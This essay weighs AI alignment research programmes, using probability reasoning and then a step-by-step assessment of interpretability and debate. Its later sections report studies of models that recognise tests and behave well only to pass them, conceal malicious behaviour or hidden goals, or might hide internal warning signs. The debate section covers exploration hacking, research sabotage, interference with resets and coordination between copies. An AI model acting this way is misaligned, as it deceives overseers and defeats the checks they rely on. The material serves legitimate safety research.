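Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to set a prior for the true values, describe how accurate the estimates are, and use Bayes' rule to combine the two. In practice this means moving each estimate towards what is typical for its class. For small probabilities it is simplest to do this on a logarithmic scale:

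adjusted chance = typical chance × (estimate / typical chance)^w

The weight w is between 0 and 1. If the true chances vary by a typical factor with logarithm t, and the estimates are wrong by a typical factor with logarithm e, then

w = t² / (t² + e²)

Suppose the typical programme in a class has a 1% chance of success, the true chances vary by a factor of three, and the estimates are also wrong by a factor of three. Then w is one half, and an estimate of 9% becomes 1% × √9, or 3%. The adjustment is large, but the highest of ten such estimates will typically be about 10%, so 9% is unremarkable.

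The 3% is a median, so the true chance is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average is about 4%, because errors by the same factor are larger in percentage points when the true chance is higher than 3%. For example, doubling 3% adds 3 percentage points, while halving it subtracts only 1.5. A funder calculating expected value should use the average.

Shrinking the estimates leaves the ranking of programmes in the same class unchanged if every estimate is equally reliable, but can reverse it if reliability differs. For example, a speculative programme might have an estimated 9% chance of success, with a typical error of a factor of ten, while a better-understood programme in the same class has an estimated 4% chance, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. Shrinking lowers the first estimate to 1.5% and the second only to 3.4%.

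A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, raises this as a concern about AI safety. The commenter cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on cases where an extreme result mostly indicates unreliability. The value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving people cash, so ranking causes by raw estimates could put safety research too high. The same would apply to a ranking of alignment programmes that mixed well-tested methods with new ones.

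The shrunken estimate depends on the typical chance, and so on the reference class the estimator chooses. If the typical chance were 0.1%, the estimate of 9% would shrink to 0.9%. But a tenfold difference in the typical chance changes the result only about threefold here. An estimator who doesn't shrink the estimates is also making an assumption, that they contain no error worth correcting.

### Can people judge such small chances?

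Researchers know fairly little about how well people compare small chances. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance, but treat it as much more likely than it is when someone asks them to think about it. A survey about a neglected research programme may therefore raise people's estimates merely by asking for them.

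The form of the question also affects people's estimates. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the people behind the XPT, the institute's tournament on risks to humanity's survival, said the team had been surprised by how much answers in a survey of the public depended on whether it used probabilities or odds. They expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. They also described the forecasting of low probabilities as "very little studied".

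In geopolitical forecasting, at least, people can make useful distinctions among low probabilities. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that replacing forecasters' numbers with words, or with a scale of only a few categories, made the forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Rounding every small chance to "very unlikely" may therefore discard useful information.

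Geopolitical forecasters can make many forecasts and see how they turn out, but nobody has that kind of record for alignment programmes. Even 300 finished programmes might not show which of two observers was right. Suppose one observer gives each programme a 1 in 100 chance of success and the other gives each 1 in 300. The first expects three successes and the second expects one. If two programmes succeed, that result had a 22% chance by the first observer's estimate and 18% by the second's, so it hardly favours either. Cousin_it's remark about small probabilities is therefore fair as a point about checking overall chances, although people may still have good reasons for preferring one estimate to another.

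A familiar frequency can help make a small probability meaningful. J. Doe, the randomly chosen American from the beginning, had a 1 in 115 chance of dying during 2000. Someone who gives a programme a 1% chance of success can ask whether they really think it is slightly more likely to succeed than Doe was to die that year.

### What extra effort adds

A researcher or funder choosing between programmes should compare what will happen if they help with what will happen if they don't. If a programme has a 20% chance of success with or without them, their help is worth nothing, even if every other programme has a smaller chance.

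Cotton-Barratt applied the model of unknown difficulty to this comparison. One more unit of effort has a k / z chance of solving the problem, where z is the effort so far and k measures tractability. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the extra unit is worth

k × B / z

This is close to an informal rule that the organisations GiveWell and 80,000 Hours had already used to compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Here B is the scale, 1/z the neglectedness, and k the tractability.

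The table compares a well-studied programme with a neglected one that has the same goal. "Chance of success" means the chance that researchers succeed within the first 100,000 researcher-years of work.

| | Well-studied programme | Neglected programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 3% | 1% |
| Researcher-years so far | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that one more researcher-year brings success | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 9,200 |

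The neglected programme is a third as likely to succeed, but an extra year of work on it is about 17 times as valuable. A funder who looked only at the overall chances would pick the wrong programme.

Cotton-Barratt thought errors in judging tractability would usually matter less than errors in the other two factors, because the amount of work remaining affects the result only logarithmically. The exceptions are goals that are impossible or plainly out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars.

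Philosophical methods for aligning AGI look like the neglected programme, and the main worry is that they are out of reach for now. If nobody can think of an experiment to run, an extra researcher-year may add almost nothing. In the example, the neglected programme would lose its lead if each extra researcher-year were worth less than about 6% of the figure in the table.

Other people's work also matters, because extra effort often only brings forward a solution they would have found later. Cotton-Barratt estimated the value of extra spending on fusion power, using guesses of $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they had so far. On those guesses, each extra dollar produces $22 of benefit, almost entirely from having fusion slightly earlier. This method is less suitable for AI alignment,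 which may have a deadline. If companies build superintelligence in 2040, moving a solution from 2041 to 2039 could be decisive, but moving it from 2060 to 2059 would make no difference. An estimator should then work out how much the extra work raises the chance of finishing before the deadline.

### Programmes that succeed or fail together

If people are already working on one programme, the value of another depends on whether it would succeed in cases where the existing one fails. Suppose two programmes each have a 5% chance:

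| How the two programmes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Either both succeed or both fail | 5% |
| There is a 10% chance that the problem is tractable, and each then has an independent 50% chance | 7.5% |
| They are independent | 9.75% |
| They can't both succeed | 10% |

A programme with a lower chance of success can be the better one to add. Suppose researchers already have one programme with a 5% chance. A second, similar programme also has a 5% chance, but the first would succeed in 80% of the cases where the second does, so adding the second raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only 1 percentage point. Adding a programme with an independent 3% chance instead would raise it by 2.85 points.

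Because of this, someone who thinks, as cousin_it does, that mindless methods are more promising still has a reason to want some work on mindful ones. The case for that work is strongest if the two kinds of method would fail for different reasons. It is weaker if Goodhart's curse threatens both, or if alignment of any kind is intractable in the time available.

Splitting a team between two programmes leaves fewer researchers on each. If the full team would give either of two independent programmes a 5% chance of success, and half the team would give each 2.5%, splitting the team gives a 4.9% chance that at least one succeeds, slightly less than keeping the team together. But the first researchers on a programme often add more than later ones do. If half the team gives each programme a 4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 7.8%.

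### Missing a good method or trusting a bad one

So far the only loss from a failed programme has been the effort people put into it. Worley was more worried about trusting a method that fails (a false positive), and would accept missing more good methods (false negatives) to avoid this. Worley's later *Comparing AI alignment approaches to minimize false positive* uses the same rule to compare whole approaches to alignment.

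In the paper's abstract, Worley uses "false positive" to mean pursuing a research programme that unexpectedly fails, but in the introduction it means believing that an alignment scheme will work when it won't. A failed research programme wastes time and money, but it causes a catastrophe only if someone relies on its result.

Relying on a method requires much more confidence than researching it. Suppose trusting a bad method does 99 times as much harm as passing over a good one. People should then rely on a method only if its chance of working is above 99%. If researching it takes one unit of resources and success would be worth 1,000, the research is worth doing when the chance is above 0.1%, so a method with a 1% chance is well worth researching but far too risky to use.

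When daozaich objected that the main risk was wasting effort on strategies that don't suit the kind of AI people eventually build, Worley preferred wasted effort to a higher chance of catastrophe. That is a good answer about which method to rely on, but it doesn't show that researchers should avoid unlikely methods. Wasted effort also does harm when there is a deadline, because years spent on an unsuitable method can't be spent on one that might have prevented the catastrophe.

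Worley's better reply is that research on unlikely methods can lead people to trust bad ones. According to the paper, researchers who try more ideas they think unlikely to work will get more false positives. Suppose they study 100 methods that each have a 1% chance of being good, and their final test passes every good method and 5% of the bad ones. On average, one good method and about five bad ones will pass, so a method that passes has only a 17% chance of being good. If they instead study ten methods that each have a 5% chance of being good, a method that passes has a 51% chance.

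This is a reason to demand stronger evidence for unlikely methods before using them, but not necessarily a reason to avoid studying them. Raising the probability that a method works from 1% to 99% takes evidence about 9,800 times as likely if it works as if it doesn't. Starting from 5%, the ratio is about 1,900. If nobody can devise such a strict test, or if companies would use a method whatever the test showed, Worley's caution also applies to the research. Some plans are also dangerous even to attempt. One commenter on landfish's post pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem.

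The 99% threshold makes sense only if people can wait. If someone else is about to build an unaligned AGI, rejecting an imperfect method may also end in catastrophe. When the only outcomes are success and catastrophe, people should use the method if it is more likely to succeed than waiting. For example, if waiting has a 30% chance of a good outcome, a method with a 50% chance is the better choice. Worley's preference for false negatives holds only "all else equal", and a race between developers would break that condition.

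The danger of a false positive also depends on whether people would notice the failure in time. If a method built for an AGI with a mind visibly has no effect on an AGI without one, researchers have wasted their effort, as daozaich feared. But if a mindless AGI can at first resemble one with a mind, as Worley suggested to Michaël Trazzi, a philosophical method could pass its tests and fail after people had begun relying on it. By Worley's own standard, this risk counts heavily against the methods Worley recommended.

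## Interpretability and debate assessed step by step

Interpretability researchers try to work out what an AI model is doing from the numbers it computes internally. Debate is a way of training AI in which two systems argue over a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. In both programmes, some steps have advanced much further than others.

Researchers mostly describe the prospects of interpretability and debate in words rather than numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, used to see interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal". After interviewing Nanda in 2025, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was "probably dead". The researchers who have set out the case for debate most fully call themselves optimistic, but say that nobody can yet make a strong argument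 for relying on it. Dearnaley guesses that alignment researchers have done 10–20% of the work, but this figure is for the whole field and can't be applied to either programme.

### Finding features inside a model

To tell from a model's internal workings whether it is safe to rely on, interpretability researchers must find meaningful features, show that these cause the model's behaviour, cover enough of the model, detect faults that other methods miss, and do all this in models stronger than today's.

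A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, which each layer of the model updates. A concept often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of these numbers. Researchers can look for a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each component, or latent, will match a concept people understand.

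In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. They trained detectors of harmful requests on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. Others, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question, only looked harmful.

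The team expected the latents to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data. But the probe scored about 0.999 out of 1 on those prompts. A single latent could not even fit the training prompts. Around 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

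Both the latents' failure and the probe's success surprised Smith and colleagues. The probe's success suggests that a concept may be easy to find if researchers know which one they want and have labelled examples of it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes were simple and boring but worked. The latents' failure seems to weaken the hope that an autoencoder would supply a ready-made dictionary of a model's concepts.

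The experiment could not show why the latents failed. The autoencoder may have missed the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of any concepts the model uses. Smith and colleagues found that a probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts when they fitted it to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder was discarding some useful information.

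They thought a single negative result shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, because autoencoders might suit other tasks better. But three other projects, on probing, making models forget information and steering their behaviour, had also found poor results. Several failures matter more than one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose autoencoders would beat simpler methods on half of the tasks people try if they were a big step forward, and on a tenth otherwise. One failure would then multiply the odds that they are a big step forward by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and four independent failures would multiply them by about 0.1.

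*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders. Two members of the team had also worked on the DeepMind study, so the real failures were not fully independent. The overlap is less worrying because the team had wanted the opposite result. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a better method to compare against.

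One critic who had doubted this kind of interpretability for years called the outcome foreseeable. Someone who expected these failures has little reason to revise their estimate. DeepMind's team, however, had predicted the opposite, and it moved most of its effort elsewhere.

The team still found autoencoders useful for exploring data. One latent responded to question marks, which revealed that all the questions in the training data were in the harmless set. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless. Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar flaws with simpler methods, so even this success is limited evidence for autoencoders.

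Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a more general mistake. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how closely an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations with a given number of latents. The scores improved, but the researchers didn't know what better scores would allow them to do. If the scores would have improved whether or not autoencoders were going to be useful, the improvement had an update factor close to 1.

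### Do the features cause behaviour?

A probe can detect information that a model contains but never uses. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a detailed test of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model ready to say particular words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation at one point in a text would change the final layer's activations at that point and later ones. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

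J = average of (change in final activation / change in this layer's activation)

J is a matrix because every number in one activation can affect every number in the other. Multiplying an activation by J estimates its effect on the final layer, and the model's output table then turns that estimate into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues called this tool the Jacobian lens, and they called the patterns made from a few of its directions the J-space. The averaging picks out words the model is generally ready to output, including ones that never appear in its answer. When they had a model work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7.

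They also swapped concepts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and they replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". Asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, the model answered "Bonjour", and asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered "Franc". But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, describes the result.

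The lens selects directions only by their effect on the model's words, so changing those directions should change what the model says. It was less obvious that the same directions would carry intermediate steps of reasoning, or that fluent writing would hardly depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues found this wider role "rather surprisingly". It is stronger evidence than the change in vocabulary because they did not choose the directions for it.

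Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, but Nanda independently reproduced some of the findings in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Showing that some features cause some behaviour is therefore the most advanced of the five steps. This evidence doesn't establish that researchers can find the cause of any behaviour they choose.

### How much of the model must researchers cover?

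The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, but that could still be enough. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". If dangerous plans need that kind of reasoning, the lens covers the part of the model they depend on.

A harmful habit that needs no such reasoning could lie outside it. The lens also works with single vocabulary items, which may be words or parts of words, so it can miss concepts that need several. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for these concepts. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

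Other researchers want to understand models completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), also from December, measures progress by the size of circuits, the sets of internal parts that produce a behaviour. In 2022 a well-known study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They checked that each behaviour persisted when they replaced everything outside its circuit with average values.

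The circuits are hundreds of times smaller, but they come from models that the team built to be easier to understand. Simple circuits are more likely to turn up in such models, so finding them there is weaker evidence about ordinary models. Gao expects the methods to extend to existing models and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures Gao's team can devise.

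### Faults that other tests miss

Interpretability has already helped with at least one practical safety problem. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction connected with this test awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

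Google DeepMind uses this case to argue that partial understanding can be enough. The researchers knew little about how Sonnet recognised tests, and autoencoders did no better than a direction derived from one pair of prompts. The true rate might have been higher than 8%, because the correction was only partial, or lower, if subtracting the direction changed the model's behaviour in other ways. The result shows that the original 0% was unreliable, but the correct figure is less certain.

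Gurnee and colleagues report similar discoveries with the lens. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space during some tests, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The second discovery is weaker evidence that the lens can find unknown faults, because researchers had put the fault there and knew what to look for. An earlier exercise was closer to a real search. One group gave a model a hidden goal, and another group tried to find it without knowing what it was, though they did know there was something to find.

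Nobody can yet test whether these methods will work on much stronger models. According to Google DeepMind, most existing techniques already struggle with large models that take many actions and write long chains of reasoning. Also, if developers train a model until its internal warning signs disappear, it may learn to hide them while continuing to misbehave.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words reversed most of the improvement, so here the words were connected to the behaviour. But the experiment also shows that training can change what the lens displays, and a model under pressure to look safe might learn to display the same words without behaving better.

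| Step | Best evidence | Expected or surprising? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find meaningful features | A linear probe scored about 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts, and autoencoder latents did worse (Smith and colleagues) | Both results surprised the researchers | Reliably finding concepts that nobody thought to label |
| Show that they cause behaviour | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers but not the language it wrote in (Gurnee and colleagues) | The change in words was expected, the wider role in reasoning was not | Explaining behaviour that researchers did not choose for its convenience |
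| Cover enough of the model | The J-space holds under 10% of the variation, and some circuits need only about six parts (Gao) | Small circuits are less surprising in models built to have them | Agreeing how much is enough, and reaching it in ordinary models |
| Detect faults that other methods miss | Bad behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to about 8% after researchers reduced its awareness of tests | Surprising, since the fix needed only two prompts | Finding faults that nobody suspects, with few false alarms |
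| Hold up in stronger models | Some methods work on models as large as Sonnet 4.5 | Mostly expected | Models that differ from today's or have learned to hide their reasoning |

### What debate would have to achieve

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI by debate in 2018. People may be unable to check a superhuman system's answer, but they might be able to judge an argument about it if an equally capable system points out the flaws. The debaters focus on the point where they disagree most, so the judge sees only a small part of the possible arguments. Irving's group compared this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better, although it follows only one of the possible continuations.

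*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a system. Most of the authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI agent does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours on something that would take a person one to two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing data.

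The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

All four claims must hold for the argument to work, so they are required steps for this use of debate, though not for every use. Debate might still help people judge some answers even if nobody could guarantee the fourth.

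### Has training found the best strategies?

The first claim requires an approximate equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do much better by changing how it plays. Ordinary training should move the debaters towards one by rewarding good play. The main obstacle is exploration hacking, where a debater avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use an effective objection, to keep people from learning about it.

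Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting whether a debater is holding back. One is to freeze the first debater and continue training its opponent. If the first debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it hadn't been holding back. But they don't know how to obtain a reliable guarantee, and call this a major gap. They also cite a result showing that a computer can quickly find the equilibrium of certain games when every option fits in a table. This gives little reassurance about debate, because its possible arguments would never fit in a table.

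### Does winning require honesty?

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that explores every argument and counterargument and puts each one to a judge. They assume that it would usually reach the truth, although running it would take far too many resources. Debate has to reach the same answers with far fewer.

An early theoretical result is encouraging. If debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with limited time can use debate with cross-examination to settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false answer into so many plausible parts that neither side can find the mistake. In older forms of debate, this is enough to force a draw.

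A newer form, prover-estimator debate, is meant to prevent this. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The rewards should make obfuscation a losing strategy. In May 2025, before the protocol was published, Buhl and colleagues believed it would work and said this would be substantial progress, but they still considered the question open.

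Even a proof would establish only part of the second claim. The protocol works only on stable questions, meaning those whose final answer doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but useless. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence yet that questions about AI research are stable enough. A proof that the protocol defeats obfuscation for stable questions would be a large advance for anyone who had thought obfuscation unbeatable, but it wouldn't change the chance that questions about AI research are stable.

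The judges must also be good enough. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but the agent would learn to exploit any bias they share. Researchers can compare people's judgements with correct answers in mathematics, but doing well there doesn't guarantee good judgement about which research plan is best. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

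By their account, experiments in 2023 and 2024 with human and AI debaters gave mixed results. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when this advantage was smaller or absent. Most tests used one set of reading-comprehension questions and short, simple debates.

The success was less surprising given that a debater who has read a text can tell the judge what is in it. With superhuman AI, the judge might see all the same information as the debaters and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Experiments in which the debaters have no information advantage test that difficulty more directly, so their poor results count for more. Those results don't rule out debate, because neither the debaters nor the protocols were very advanced.

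### How few errors are safe?

Buhl and colleagues support the third claim by having the developer continue debate training while the agent works. If unfamiliar tasks make the agent less honest, further training should correct this. This assumes a few errors can't do serious damage before the next round of training. For the fourth claim, they suppose an agent must take at least Z bad actions to sabotage a project, and then estimate the probability that it will take that many.

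Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs at least ten bad ones to carry out sabotage. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If each has a 1% chance, it is 54%. Underestimating the chance per action by a factor of ten could therefore make sabotage seem negligible when it is more likely than not.

A scheming agent's errors may also not be independent. At a rate of 0.1%, it would make about 100 bad actions over 100 runs, enough to sabotage ten runs if it could save them for those runs. The authors reset the data centre partly to prevent this, but they acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating. They also expect their argument to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, because a single bad action by one of these might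 be catastrophic.

| Claim | Best evidence in the 2025 sketch | Expected or surprising? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finds near-optimal play | Fast methods exist for games small enough to fit in a table | Expected, but of little relevance to debate | A guarantee against exploration hacking, and proof that realistic training can find the equilibrium |
| Near-optimal play is mostly honest | A proof for debaters with unlimited computing power, and experiments where judges did better if the debaters knew more | The experimental gains were largely expected, and their failure to carry over is more informative | Obfuscated arguments, stability and biases that judges share |
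| Errors stay rare in use | An argument that continued training corrects any drift | Expected if a few errors are harmless | Evidence that the training is frequent enough, and another method where a single error could be disastrous |
| Rare errors do no serious harm | An analysis of sabotage through research papers, one of three listed threats | Largely a result of choosing a restricted setting | The other two threats, subtle sabotage and coordination between runs |

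### Disputes over interpretability

The main dispute over interpretability is about the premise that complete understanding is a necessary step. Google DeepMind's team rejects this premise and points to useful results from partial understanding. Gao replies that a method is more likely to keep working in future models, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works. Better evidence that complete understanding is possible wouldn't settle the dispute, because DeepMind's researchers could accept that evidence and still think people can make AI safe without complete understanding.

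Gao says that complete understanding "might not even be possible" but considers the potential benefit worth the risk. A commenter on Gao's post is more pessimistic, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of an AI in their head. The commenter adds that answering one question at a time wouldn't help, because even one fully reliable answer would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it. Gao and the commenter seem to differ mainly over how small the chance of success is.

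The commenter then considered a weaker goal, explanations that fall short of proof but are much better than those pragmatic methods provide. The practical problem with this goal is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call this goal "ambitious". Some of the disagreement was only about that word, since the commenter liked most of the projects Gao had in mind and wanted them to continue.

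They also disagree about what counts as progress. DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, while Gao is willing to use measures of how completely a circuit explains a behaviour. The dispute is over whether better scores on Gao's measures make safe AI more likely. DeepMind's experience with autoencoders gives reason to doubt this, because the team could infer little about usefulness from better scores. Gao's measures are stricter, but nobody has shown that they predict success at the final goal. Practical tasks can mislead too. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could do well on tests by catching only explicit admissions, but miss real deception.

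Different time horizons explain only part of the disagreement. DeepMind's researchers want work to pay off within about ten years and particularly value results within two to five. They add that they would want frequent practical tests even if AGI were 20 years away, so a longer deadline would not bring them all the way to Gao's position. Another commenter, who favours ambitious work, thought that people who disagreed about its promise might only be using different standards. This commenter used "promising" to mean that the work could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

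A critic of the pragmatic programme objected that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from major discoveries. Someone replied that most progress is incremental. This exchange rests on the premise that alignment needs a fundamental breakthrough. If it does, many useful partial results may barely change the chance of success.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* replies to both statements without taking a side. It credits the pragmatic programme with testing its ideas on real behaviour, but argues that each programme misses something important.

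### Disputes over debate

Some disagreements about debate are about how serious a problem is. People can agree that judges have biases and still differ on whether training will make those biases harmless or disastrous. Trial debates on questions with known answers could reduce this disagreement.

Buhl and colleagues hope that an isolated AI could do alignment research that helps people control more dangerous systems later. This plan depends on a disputed premise, that an AI can do valuable research in a restricted setting. If such research always requires giving an AI enough freedom to do serious harm, the plan fails even if the debaters are almost always honest.

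*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases in general, arguing that alignment researchers too often use them only to justify a system they have already built. In industries where accidents kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The objection applies only partly to the 2025 sketch, which covers training, use and continued retraining. But the sketch begins with a chosen technique and works through only one of its three threats in detail. An engineer could therefore accept all four claims about debate and still think the developer had overlooked a serious hazard.

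### How the least advanced step changes the ranking

Invented figures can illustrate how much a comparison of the two programmes depends on the steps people know least about. Suppose interpretability has a 20% chance of completing every step except the last, which is holding up in stronger models, and debate has a 10% chance of completing every step except the first, which is training the debaters to play almost as well as possible. The table shows which programme is more likely to succeed as the chances of these two remaining steps vary.

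| Chance that interpretability holds up in stronger models | Debate's first claim: 5% | Debate's first claim: 20% | Debate's first claim: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Interpretability, 1% to 0.5% | Debate, 2% to 1% | Debate, 5% to 1% |
| 20% | Interpretability, 4% to 0.5% | Interpretability, 4% to 2% | Debate, 5% to 4% |
| 50% | Interpretability, 10% to 0.5% | Interpretability, 10% to 2% | Interpretability, 10% to 5% |

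Interpretability is twice as likely as debate to complete the better-understood steps, but this advantage is small compared with the tenfold range of estimates for each of the other steps. More experiments with probes would do little to settle the ranking unless they also showed how well probes would work in stronger models.

The dispute over complete understanding can matter even more. Suppose the 20% for interpretability's first four steps consists of a 25% chance of covering enough of the model and an 80% chance of completing the other three. If safety requires complete understanding, the 25% might fall to 1%. If partial understanding is enough and existing methods already provide it, the 25% becomes 100%. With both of the least advanced steps at 20%, debate has a 2% chance of success, while interpretability's depends on the answer:

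| How much of the model researchers must understand | Interpretability's chance of success |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.16% |
| More than they do now, but not all | 4% |
| No more than they do now | 16% |

Two people could therefore agree about every experiment and still rank the programmes in opposite orders, because they disagree about what interpretability is for.

The table also treats the programmes as separate, although debate may need interpretability. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling out exploration hacking will take new methods for looking inside a model. Suppose debate's first claim has a 40% chance if interpretability researchers develop such methods and a 5% chance if they don't. If the researchers have a 20% chance of succeeding, the first claim has a 12% chance overall. A funder who thinks debate is the better programme might then help it more by funding interpretability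 research than by funding debate directly.
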